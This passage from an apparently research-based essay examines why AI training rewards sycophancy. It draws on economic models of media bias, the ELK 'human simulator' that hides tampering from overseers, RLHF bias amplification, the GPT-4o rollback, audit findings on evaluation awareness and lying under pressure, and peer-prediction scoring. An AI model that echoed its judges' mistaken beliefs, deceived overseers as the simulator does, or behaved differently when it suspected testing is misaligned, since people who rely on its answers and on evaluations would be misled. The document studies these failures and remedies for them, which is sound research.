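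When the truth never comes out, the model has more than one equilibrium, and the formula describes the most informative one. In another, a normal newspaper ignores its signal and prints R at random 70% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro have a good reason for choosing the most informative equilibrium. If there is any positive chance that the truth will emerge, the model has only one equilibrium, which approaches the formula's value as that chance shrinks to zero.

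Averaged over all stories, the damage looks small. A reader who believes a normal newspaper will be right 77.9% of the time instead of 80%. But while the slant raises the newspaper's accuracy from 80% to 84% when readers' leaning is correct, it cuts accuracy to 63% when their leaning is wrong and they need correcting.

The slant doesn't even benefit the newspaper. Readers expect it, so in equilibrium neither story improves the newspaper's reputation, and readers will pay less for a report they know is slanted. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if λ is small and the bias doesn't shrink to zero as λ does, the newspaper would be strictly better off if something forced it to report honestly, and readers would be no worse off. The newspaper can't just promise to be honest, because once readers believed the promise, the newspaper would gain by slanting its reports.

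In earlier economic models of media bias, readers, reporters or governments wanted the distortion. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, it arises even when readers want only to be right. On this point their model directly supports the structural claim, because making the readers less vain would not remove the distortion.

### When the truth may come out

Now suppose readers always learn the truth afterwards, so that μ = 1. A high-quality newspaper is never wrong, so a single exposed error proves a newspaper is normal. A normal newspaper therefore does best to print whatever it thinks is most likely to be true, which in this model is what its signal indicates.

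Between these extremes, the bias falls as μ rises and reaches zero at a threshold below 1. Above that threshold, a normal newspaper reports every signal honestly, even though the truth sometimes stays hidden.

In the example, suppose that the newspaper's profits are proportional to its reputation, that it shares its readers' 70% leaning towards R, and that readers expect it to be honest. It has just received the signal l. If the truth never comes out, printing R gives it a reputation of 11.1% and printing L gives it 8.1%, a difference of about 3.1 percentage points before rounding. If the truth does come out, its reputation is 12.2% if it was right and zero if it was wrong. Given the signal, L is true with probability 63%, so its expected reputation in this case is 7.7% if it prints L and 4.5% if it prints R, a difference of about 3.2 points. The newspaper therefore does better to be honest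 when μ, the probability that the truth comes out, is above about 49%. If the newspaper had no initial leaning, it would be more confident in its signal, and the threshold would be about 30%.

Gentzkow and Shapiro look for signs of this in subjects where everyone soon learns the truth. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. A forecaster who expected snow in New Mexico in July would have no reason to hide such a surprising forecast, since everyone would know the next day whether it was right. Sports predictions are a better test, because fans have strong feelings and little at stake. Between 1994 and 2000, sports editors at the *New York Times* picked the New York Giants more often than average, relative to the betting odds, and the New York Jets less often, so they didn't favour the home teams overall. Both findings fit the model, but they don't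 isolate the effect of checking, since forecasting a football game differs from reporting on a war in many other ways.

Rival newspapers can also do the checking. In an extended version of the model, one newspaper breaks a story and its competitors then learn the truth, which they report honestly to protect their own reputations. The first newspaper therefore risks exposure, and with enough competitors the bias disappears. This works only because the competitors find out the truth for themselves. If one owner controls all the newspapers and they are of the same quality, each one confirms the first report whether or not it was true, and adding more of them makes no difference. A company might have a similar problem if it used a second language model to check the first and had trained both on the same judges' labels.

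In some models, checking doesn't ensure complete honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert whose reputation depends on both the report and what turns out to be true. The expert typically still has reason to misreport and can credibly convey only part of the information. Gentzkow and Shapiro avoid one version of this problem by assuming that the newspaper's signal is stronger than its prior. Without that assumption, a newspaper already convinced of R would print R even after receiving the signal l, because R would still be its best guess. That would do little harm in a chatbot, since users usually want its best guess rather than its raw evidence.

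### Can the judge discount copied answers?

The readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model know that newspapers slant their reports, and allow for it. A rational judge could likewise give less credit for agreement once she suspects that the answerer is copying her. This is a serious objection to the idea that agreement always benefits the answerer, and the earlier example shows how far it applies.

Suppose the answerer copies the judge's opinion with probability s and otherwise gives its own answer, which is right 90% of the time. The judge knows s but can't tell which answers it has copied. The probability that an agreeing answer is correct is now

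$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.63 + 0.07s}{0.66 + 0.34s}$$

An answer that agrees with the judge is correct with probability 0.955 if the answerer never copies the judge, but this falls to 0.70, the judge's own accuracy, if it always does. A dissenting answer is correct with probability 27/34, or about 0.794, regardless of how often the answerer copies, because a copied answer never dissents. The two probabilities are equal when the answerer copies about 53% of the time (s = 9/17).

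The discount limits copying to about 53% of answers. Below that rate, agreement still scores higher, so the answerer gains by copying more; above it, dissent scores higher. Copying at that rate raises the answerer's agreement with the judge from 66% to 84% of questions and lowers its accuracy from 90% to 79%.

How well discounting works depends on how good the answerer is. For a judge who is right 70% of the time:

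| Accuracy of the answerer's own answers | Share of answers it copies at the balance point | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 70% |
| 90% | 53% | 79% |
| 95% | 24% | 89% |
| 99% | 4% | 98% |

In the first row, discounting has no effect. A dissenting answer from an 80% accurate source is correct with probability 0.63, while the judge's unaided opinion is correct with probability 0.70. She should therefore find her own view more plausible than the dissent, even if she knows that agreement is no evidence. With this judge, discounting discourages the answerer from matching her only once its accuracy exceeds about 84.5%.

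The judge must also know how much the answerer copies her. She could work this out from how often they agree, but only if she already knew how accurate the answerer is when it doesn't copy. A labeller who sees two answers to one question and then moves on can't observe how often the answerer agrees with her.

A more sophisticated judge might do better. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) applies this line of economic theory to the training of chatbots. In its basic model, two chatbots answer the same question. One knows the answer, while the other has no information and can only invent something plausible. The judge tries to pick the informed one. The correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge's estimate of it is accurate to within some distance ε, so she can rule out any answer further than ε from her estimate.

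If only one answer survives, she picks it. If both survive, they are equally likely to be correct, and how she breaks the tie affects how the chatbots answer. If she tosses a coin, the uninformed chatbot does best by giving moderate answers, which she is least likely to rule out. If she favours the more extreme answer by the right amount, the uninformed chatbot gains nothing by giving moderate answers, and the informed one does best by telling the truth. With ε at 0.5, she picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of questioning the two would do better.

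This qualifies the structural claim, because a judge who often can't tell which answer is correct can still make honesty the best policy for an informed answerer, without ever picking an answer she finds less credible. But she has to choose the reward actively. Hörner and Onuchic note that if the reward follows mechanically from her belief about which chatbot is informed, tied answers must receive equal rewards, and the uninformed chatbot goes back to pandering. Even under the better rule, it panders somewhat if correct answers cluster around the middle or if it starts with the stronger reputation. The result also requires one chatbot to know more than the other, whereas the two answers in an RLHF comparison usually come from the same model.

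An ordinary reward model does not discount agreement while it is in use. Engineers fit it to labels that people gave to earlier answers, when agreement may have been good evidence of correctness. The language model then changes, but the reward model keeps rewarding agreement as much as before. New labels can correct this only if the labellers have noticed that the language model is copying their views and have adjusted for it.

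### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same problem in AI. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of them would end with the diamond gone and the camera tampered with so that it still showed a diamond. A system that could predict the faked picture would in some sense know about the tampering, and the report is about how to train it to tell people.

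The obvious method is to add a component that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. The hope is that it will keep answering correctly in cases people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a picture of one, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

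Training favours the simulator whenever people make mistakes. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. The direct translator will match 980 of the labels, and a perfect simulator will match all 1,000, because it makes the same 20 mistakes. If people make no mistakes, both reporters match every label, so the labels don't favour either one. Christiano and colleagues don't predict which one training would find then. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so the possibility of getting a simulator is enough for them to reject this method.

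Unlike a yes man, the human simulator doesn't need the judge to have stated an opinion, or even formed one, because it works out what she would conclude from the evidence in front of her. Hanson's remedy therefore doesn't work against it. Even if the judge hides what she thinks about a case, the simulator learns from her labels how people like her reason, and she can't easily hide that.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs showing which facts affect which others, what an AI system can observe when it makes a decision, and what its reward depends on. In their main example, an AI system receives weather reports with measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and is asked whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't record. Sunshine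 affects the measurements, so the system can make an informed guess. But the developers have no record of sunshine either, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The reward can depend only on the evaluator's best guess about the sunshine.

They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. They call a system that gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. Their results concern "robustly capable" systems, meaning systems that find the best policy for their goal however circumstances change.

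Their first theorem is that when evaluators make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will be an evaluation simulator. This is unsurprising given the definitions, since a system that maximises its reward will copy any mistake that earns reward. But it means that greater capability would not lead a model to ignore its judges' errors and answer honestly, because a more capable model would predict those errors better.

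The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favour any of the robustly capable systems that do equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator. This shows only that such a method can't guarantee honesty, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Real training methods do favour some models over others that fit the data equally well, and nobody knows whether this bias favours honest answers. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model instead of relying on its answers alone, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching.

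### What changes when the answerer is a language model

In the economic models, yes men and newspapers work out what the judge believes and match it because they expect to benefit. A language model can learn to match the judge without any such plan, because training strengthens whatever kinds of answer score well. The incentive to agree therefore doesn't depend on the calculation and self-interest that the economic models assume.

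Prendergast's trade-off between effort and honesty applies less well to language models. A firm that pays a flat wage risks getting a lazy worker, but a language model doesn't need a bonus to make an effort. A company could therefore reward only answers that someone can check. It would lose whatever judges could have taught the model about the other answers, such as how to explain them clearly. The model might also still tend to agree on questions with uncheckable answers because it had learned to agree on others.

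Newspapers also print one edition for everybody, which can protect readers from slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro consider two equally large groups of readers who lean in opposite directions. A newspaper read equally by both groups has to report honestly, because a slant that pleased one would displease the other just as much. If each group reads its own newspaper, both newspapers slant their reports. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so when users judge replies to their own prompts, it can agree with all of them. Recruiting judges with a wide range of opinions does not restore the protection if each prompt reveals what its judge believes.

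Figures for the μ threshold, such as 49%, do not transfer to training. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a newspaper caught in one error loses its whole reputation, because a high-quality newspaper would never have made it. A language model whose wrong answer fails a check loses only the reward for that answer, so how often its answers need checking has to be calculated separately. Gentzkow and Shapiro also give every story the same chance of exposure, so a newspaper can't tell which of its stories are safe to slant. But many questions put to a language model fall into recognisable kinds, and some kinds are easier to check than others. Tests can check a program, while a contractor with three minutes can't check a claim about drug interactions. A model that had learned to distinguish the two could give its best answer to the first and the judge's answer to the second, and score well on both.

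## The case that better labels would remove the incentive

Someone can accept that rewarding agreement produces yes men and still think AI companies have an ordinary data problem. If judges' preference for agreement is a bias that varies between sets of labels, researchers can measure it and engineers can correct for it.

The labels provide some support for this case. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from people voting on an open website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether each claim a user made was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

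| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is deserved, because a good reply to a valid claim usually endorses it. When the claim is invalid, the result depends heavily on the dataset. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured endorsement by a wide margin, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly opposed it. If changing the judges and instructions can make that much difference, a company can presumably choose better ones. The comparison is less informative about judges who can't check facts, since the largest differences concern moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also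 warn that when a dataset is full of valid claims, judges can reward agreement for good reasons and a model trained on their labels can still learn to agree in general.

### How training enlarges a bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out when biased labels make a model more sycophantic. They consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

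In the idealised case, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pursues reward relative to avoiding drift from the original model. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it corrects. The change in the probability of agreement is then

$$\Delta P(\text{agree}) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{E[e^{\beta r}]}$$

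with both terms calculated over the original model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(βr). If β is small, this amounts to asking whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If β is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough, even if most score poorly.

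Any such difference in reward has to come from the labels, and only some labels matter. A comparison between two agreeing answers can't favour agreement, and nor can one between two corrections. Shapira and colleagues therefore look only at mixed pairs, which contain one of each. For every mixed pair they take the log-odds that a judge prefers the agreeing answer, and they average the results:

$$B = E\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}\right]$$

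When the reward model can reproduce the judges' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward if and only if B is positive. When it can't, B has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer the agreeing answer in every mixed pair. B is then ln 1.5, about 0.405, and the reward model scores agreement higher by that amount. A model that originally agreed with the false belief 30% of the time will agree 39% of the time after training with β = 1, and 76% of the time with β = 5. A model that originally agreed 1% of the time will reach only 7% with β = 5. Training therefore increases agreement most on questions where the model already gave both answers fairly often.

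One very good correction can reverse the effect. Suppose judges prefer an agreeing answer to nine of ten possible corrections by 60 to 40, but 99% of them prefer the tenth correction, perhaps because it makes the mistake obvious. B is now about −0.095, so training makes agreement less common, even though the agreeing answer won most of its comparisons. This is encouraging for efforts to fix the labels, but it depends on whether judges can recognise the good correction.

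### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and had the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, 64 with instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

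The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour, using best-of-N sampling. A model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger N selects more strongly for what the reward model favours. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a tilt towards agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The researchers had measured the tilt on a different model's answers, so it predicted the behaviour of a model it had not been measured on.

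Engineers could therefore identify the dangerous prompts before training. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over corrections. In the example with 60% of judges, λ is 0.405, which cancels the tilt and returns the model to agreeing 30% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the original, this one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what the model learned from judges about other things. They haven't trained a model this way, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.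 The penalty doesn't lower the original 30% rate, since it only stops training from increasing it.

### Choosing different judges

Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges might favour agreement with a user's mistake because they like replies that seem supportive, or because they share the mistaken belief. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person certainly holds the belief in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent judges would produce less sycophantic models, but they didn't test this.

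Independent judges should help less when the mistake is more common. If 2% of people hold a false belief, replacing a judge who holds it with a randomly chosen one reduces the chance that the judge holds it from 100% to 2%. If 60% hold it, the chance falls only to 60%. The three datasets don't settle the conjecture, because HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differ by 20 points on invalid moral claims even though both had people judge replies in the role of the user.

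Expert judges are a more promising choice, but they don't remove the incentive to agree. If an expert who is right 95% of the time judges the answerer that is right 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule she should score an agreeing answer at 0.994 and a dissenting one at 0.321. The judge who is right 70% of the time should score them at 0.955 and 0.794, which is a much smaller gap. Expertise therefore strengthens the incentive to agree, but it also makes that incentive less harmful, because an answerer that copied the expert would be right 95% of the time. Copying her improves accuracy as long as she knows more than the answerer, but an answerer that was already right 99% of the time would get worse.

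Instructions to judges also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge, using scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values they had picked as likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them.

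### The record of fixes

One well-known fix changes the training examples so that the user's opinion no longer predicts the correct answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) credits this approach to Wei and colleagues. If users in the examples are wrong as often as they are right, a model gains nothing by agreeing with them and has to rely on the question instead. Building these examples requires knowing the correct answers, but what the model learns may carry over to questions nobody has checked, because a stated opinion looks much the same whether or not the answer is known. This training is less likely to help with a popular misconception that the user hasn't mentioned.

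Other researchers intervene inside the model. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that adjusting only the neurons most associated with sycophancy, using very little data, reduced it on several tests of Google's Gemma-2 models. Results for reward models are less consistent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests the effect of removing an internal direction meant to separate agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement. It measures how often a reward model that had favoured the correct answer stopped doing so after the user suggested a wrong one. On one set of questions, the rate for the reward model Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 36.5% to 16%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

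*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that language models are more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it arrives as a follow-up than when they evaluate both positions at once. Casual pushback, even without a reason, also swayed them more than formal criticism. This is good evidence that some sycophancy comes from the form of the conversation rather than an inability to tell which answer is right. An AI judge that sees two unattributed answers side by side should therefore produce better labels than one that is arguing with a user, but this neutral presentation can't correct a judge that is wrong about the facts.

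#### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o also supports the view that labels can be fixed, up to a point. The company believes that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the update's changes, including a new signal from users' ratings, weakened this effect. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI therefore had one reward that restrained sycophancy and another that probably encouraged it, and could choose how to weight them.

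OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were the same kind of judgement that the update had added to the reward, so they were a poor way to find out that the reward was at fault.

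OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company also promised to change its core training techniques.

#### Sycophancy in current models

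Companies have since measurably reduced sycophancy. According to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a third-party summary of the company's figures, three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but gave excessively discouraging or moralising replies slightly more often.

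Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes how the company tests for this. An AI investigator probes the model in about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. It can play the user, supply tools and restart conversations. A separate AI judge scores the model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, defined as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its earlier models, but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to lie when it judged the harm to be low.

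Anthropic points out that these scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that this suspicion influenced a choice in 35% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

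A more basic limitation is that the test measures excess, such as grovelling or a sudden change of mind, which an AI judge can spot in a transcript. If the model calmly repeats a misconception that the judge shares, the judge has no basis for marking it as sycophantic. Falling scores are therefore strong evidence that companies can reduce flattery, but they do little to show that the incentive to match what judges believe is gone.

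### Sycophancy that doesn't come from preference labels

Better preference labels will help less if models become sycophantic for other reasons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of openly documented models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training began, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the sycophancy to the original training text and the example answers used for fine-tuning.

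Their results also count against the structural claim. One model, OLMo 3, echoed users' opinions in 81.8% of cases after preference training and 93.5% after a final stage in which it was rewarded for verifiable answers. Checking answers to some questions evidently doesn't stop a model from echoing people on others, especially on matters of opinion. If most sycophancy is in place before any judge compares answers, judges' inability to verify them can't be its main source in these models.

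Part of the disagreement about which stage is responsible may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that counting changed answers does not separate how strongly a user's claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its initial answer. Later training mostly changes how firmly the model holds that answer.

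Cleaning the data may also be difficult. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became more likely to abandon correct answers under pushback after training on preference data with neutral content. The effect depended on which model had generated the data. Even if an engineer removed every visibly sycophantic reply from a dataset, a model trained on it could still become more sycophantic.

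### Which errors better labels remove

Labels go wrong in several ways, and the remedies differ. The contractor comparing answers about amoxicillin and the contraceptive pill might make any of these errors:

| Error | How it might happen | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | She picks an answer without reading | Better pay, more time, supervision |
| Random noise | She reads both but misjudges a close call | More labels for each question |
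| Individual opinion | She holds an unusual belief about antibiotics | Several judges with different backgrounds |
| Shared misconception | She remembers a warning that most judges also remember | Finding out whether the warning is true |

Most of the usual methods for improving labels address the errors in the first three rows. These methods are useful because such errors are common, and averaging greatly reduces some of them. If 40% of raters hold a misconception and the rest know the truth, a single rater errs 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 independently chosen raters errs only about 2% of the time.

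The same method does harm when most raters share the misconception. If 60% of them do, a single rater is wrong 60% of the time, and the majority vote of 101 raters is wrong about 98% of the time. Yet the majority labels look more reliable, because two separate panels of 101 would agree on about 96% of such questions, while two raters chosen at random would agree on 52%. A company that measured quality by agreement would conclude that its labels had improved. If it also dismissed raters who often disagreed with the majority, it would lose the ones who were right.

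### What a clean label would be

Correcting a label requires some idea of what it should have been. This is easy if the contractor was careless, since the right label is the one she would have given if she had paid attention. It is much harder if she has good reasons to be 70% sure that antibiotics weaken the pill and labels the answers accordingly. She has then made no mistake in reasoning for a statistician to correct, and her label is wrong only because the claim happens to be false.

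The company could still remove the influence of the evaluator's prior. Before showing her the answers, it could ask how likely she thinks each possibility is. It could then reward each answer by how much it changes her odds, rather than by how probable she finds it afterwards. An answer from the 90% accurate answerer always changes the odds by a factor of 9, so it would earn the same reward whether or not it agreed with her.

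This correction removes the incentive to agree without verifying the answer, so the last step of the structural argument, that only verification can remove the incentive, is too strong. But the corrected reward no longer favours the correct answer either. The model gives whatever answer it would have given anyway, which is excellent if it is right 90% of the time and the judge 70%. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the correction discards the judge's more accurate opinion. To find out which case applies, the company needs the model's track record, which requires some verified answers.

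The penalty derived by Shapira and colleagues similarly requires knowing which beliefs are false, because it applies only to prompts that contain one. In their experiments, the benchmarks supplied the correct answers. To apply the penalty to a user who thinks antibiotics weaken the pill, engineers would first have to know that this is false, and they could then reward the correct answer instead.

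They might instead penalise agreement with every opinion a user states, true or false. Suppose the model originally agrees with a true belief 70% of the time and, with β = 1, the same preference among judges would raise this to 78%. A penalty of 0.405 would return it to 70%, cancelling the gain in accuracy.

A defender of better labels can reply that engineers need to know only the average size of the bias. They could estimate it on questions with known answers and subtract it everywhere else. This is reasonable if judges favour agreement because they enjoy it, since they should enjoy it about equally on all questions. If they favour it because they can't check the answers, the bias will be smallest on the questions they can check, and an estimate from those questions will be too low. A better estimate would come from questions that judges can't check but a few specialists have settled, which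 would still require a small amount of verification.

Even a perfect estimate would correct only for agreement with beliefs the user has expressed. If the user asks neutrally whether amoxicillin affects the pill, the prompt contains no belief to agree with, so the penalty doesn't apply, but the contractor will still prefer the answer that matches the pharmacist's warning.

### Asking judges only what is wrong

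Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, agrees that more preference data won't cure sycophancy, but attributes the problem to asking which of two answers is better. Cheng argues that this question reduces accuracy, tone, detail and much else to a single choice, which still reflects agreement with the user because agreement tends to go with perceived quality. Asking what is wrong with an answer should work better, in Cheng's view, because errors are separate and verifiable, and a model that learns to avoid enough of them will be left with mostly acceptable answers. Cheng would keep positive preferences for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and tone, and use prohibitions for safety, logic and factual accuracy.

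The position paper reports no new experiments. Its best supporting evidence is negative sample reinforcement, a method that penalises a model's incorrect solutions without rewarding its correct ones. This method has matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks. But those benchmarks have answer keys, so the result shows that penalties alone can be enough when somebody knows which solutions are wrong.

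Cheng's example of a factual error is the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, which almost any judge would correctly reject. But asking the contractor to find the error in two answers about antibiotics would not help her. She would reject the answer that says antibiotics make no difference because she thinks it is probably false, and on a yes/no question, rejecting one answer amounts to choosing the other.

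Asking judges to look for errors does help when part of an answer is easier to check than the whole. A judge who can't tell whether a drug interaction is real may still find in a minute that a cited study doesn't exist, or that the second paragraph contradicts the first. Labels based on such errors don't depend on her prior opinion of the answer, so a model gains nothing by matching that opinion. But if she finds no errors in either of two answers, the labels can't distinguish between them.

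## The case that truth can be rewarded without checking it

A judge who thinks an answer is probably wrong doesn't have to reward it less. Her belief should follow from her evidence, but she can choose the reward for the behaviour it will produce. The boss in Prendergast's model could have paid her workers by some rule other than closeness to her own estimate, and the judge in Hörner and Onuchic's model does better by breaking ties in a particular way. Peer prediction goes further by leaving the judge's opinion out of the score and comparing people's answers only with one another.

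The simplest such rule pays people for giving the same answer as others. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, explains why it fails. Everyone can collect the full reward by always reporting the same thing, so nobody has a reason to look into the question. Anyone with an unusual opinion also has a reason to hide it, so people try to please the crowd instead of the judge. The more successful rules pay for answers that are more common than people expected.

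### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, proposed the best-known of these rules in 2004 and called it the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the other respondents will choose each option. Anyone who chose option k then receives an information score of

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who chose k and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 80% of people will answer "yes" to a yes/no question, and only 60% do. "Yes" scores ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 and "no" scores ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, so the minority answer earns more. Respondents also receive a prediction score, which is higher the closer their predictions come to the actual shares.

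Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why this should make people honest, using a survey question about whether people have exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so tend to think it is more common than people who haven't. Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects the average prediction to be too low, because it includes predictions from people who haven't, and so thinks "yes" is likely to be surprisingly common. By the same reasoning, people who haven't exaggerated think "no" is likely to be surprisingly common.

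The same thing happens with the antibiotic question. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 90% or 60% of people believe amoxicillin weakens the contraceptive pill. Each respondent then treats their own opinion as a sample of one. By Bayes' rule, those who believe it predict that 78% of people will say yes, and those who don't predict 66%. If everyone else is honest, the information scores a respondent can expect are:

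| What the respondent believes | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin weakens the pill | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| It makes no difference | −0.12 | 0.17 |

Respondents who think amoxicillin makes no difference expect about two thirds of people to disagree with them, and they still do better by saying what they think. A rule that rewarded agreement would have led them to say that it does make a difference.

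Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Prelec's proof assumes many respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and revise them by Bayes' rule. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions. For instance, people who share an opinion often make very different predictions.

Experimenters tested the truth-serum rule on 133 people by asking which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. In one group they paid $25 to the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores, and in a control group they paid a randomly chosen third. The truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones, even when the experimenters offered everyone an extra ten cents for each item they claimed to know.

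Weaver and Prelec had told the truth-serum group that honesty would score better, which alone may have changed some people's behaviour. But in another experiment, they paid people by their scores without explaining the rule, and false claims still became rarer as the survey went on. That experiment is closer to how a language model is trained, since the model learns from its scores without needing to understand the rule behind them.

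### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to free-form answers from language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without seeing the others and then after reading one of them. The answer it has read, called the source, earns the increase in log-probability of the answer it is predicting, called the target:

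$$\log \Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log \Pr(\text{target})$$

If the weak model gives a particular target a 10% chance of appearing, and raises this to 25% after reading the source, the source scores ln 2.5, or 0.92. A source that contains only what the weak model already expected leaves the probability at 10% and scores zero. An answerer therefore gains nothing by repeating what the weak model believes, whereas a judge who scored by plausibility would reward the repetition. The rule relies on well-informed answers being more useful for prediction. People who can solve a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, but those who get it wrong can rarely guess the right solution.

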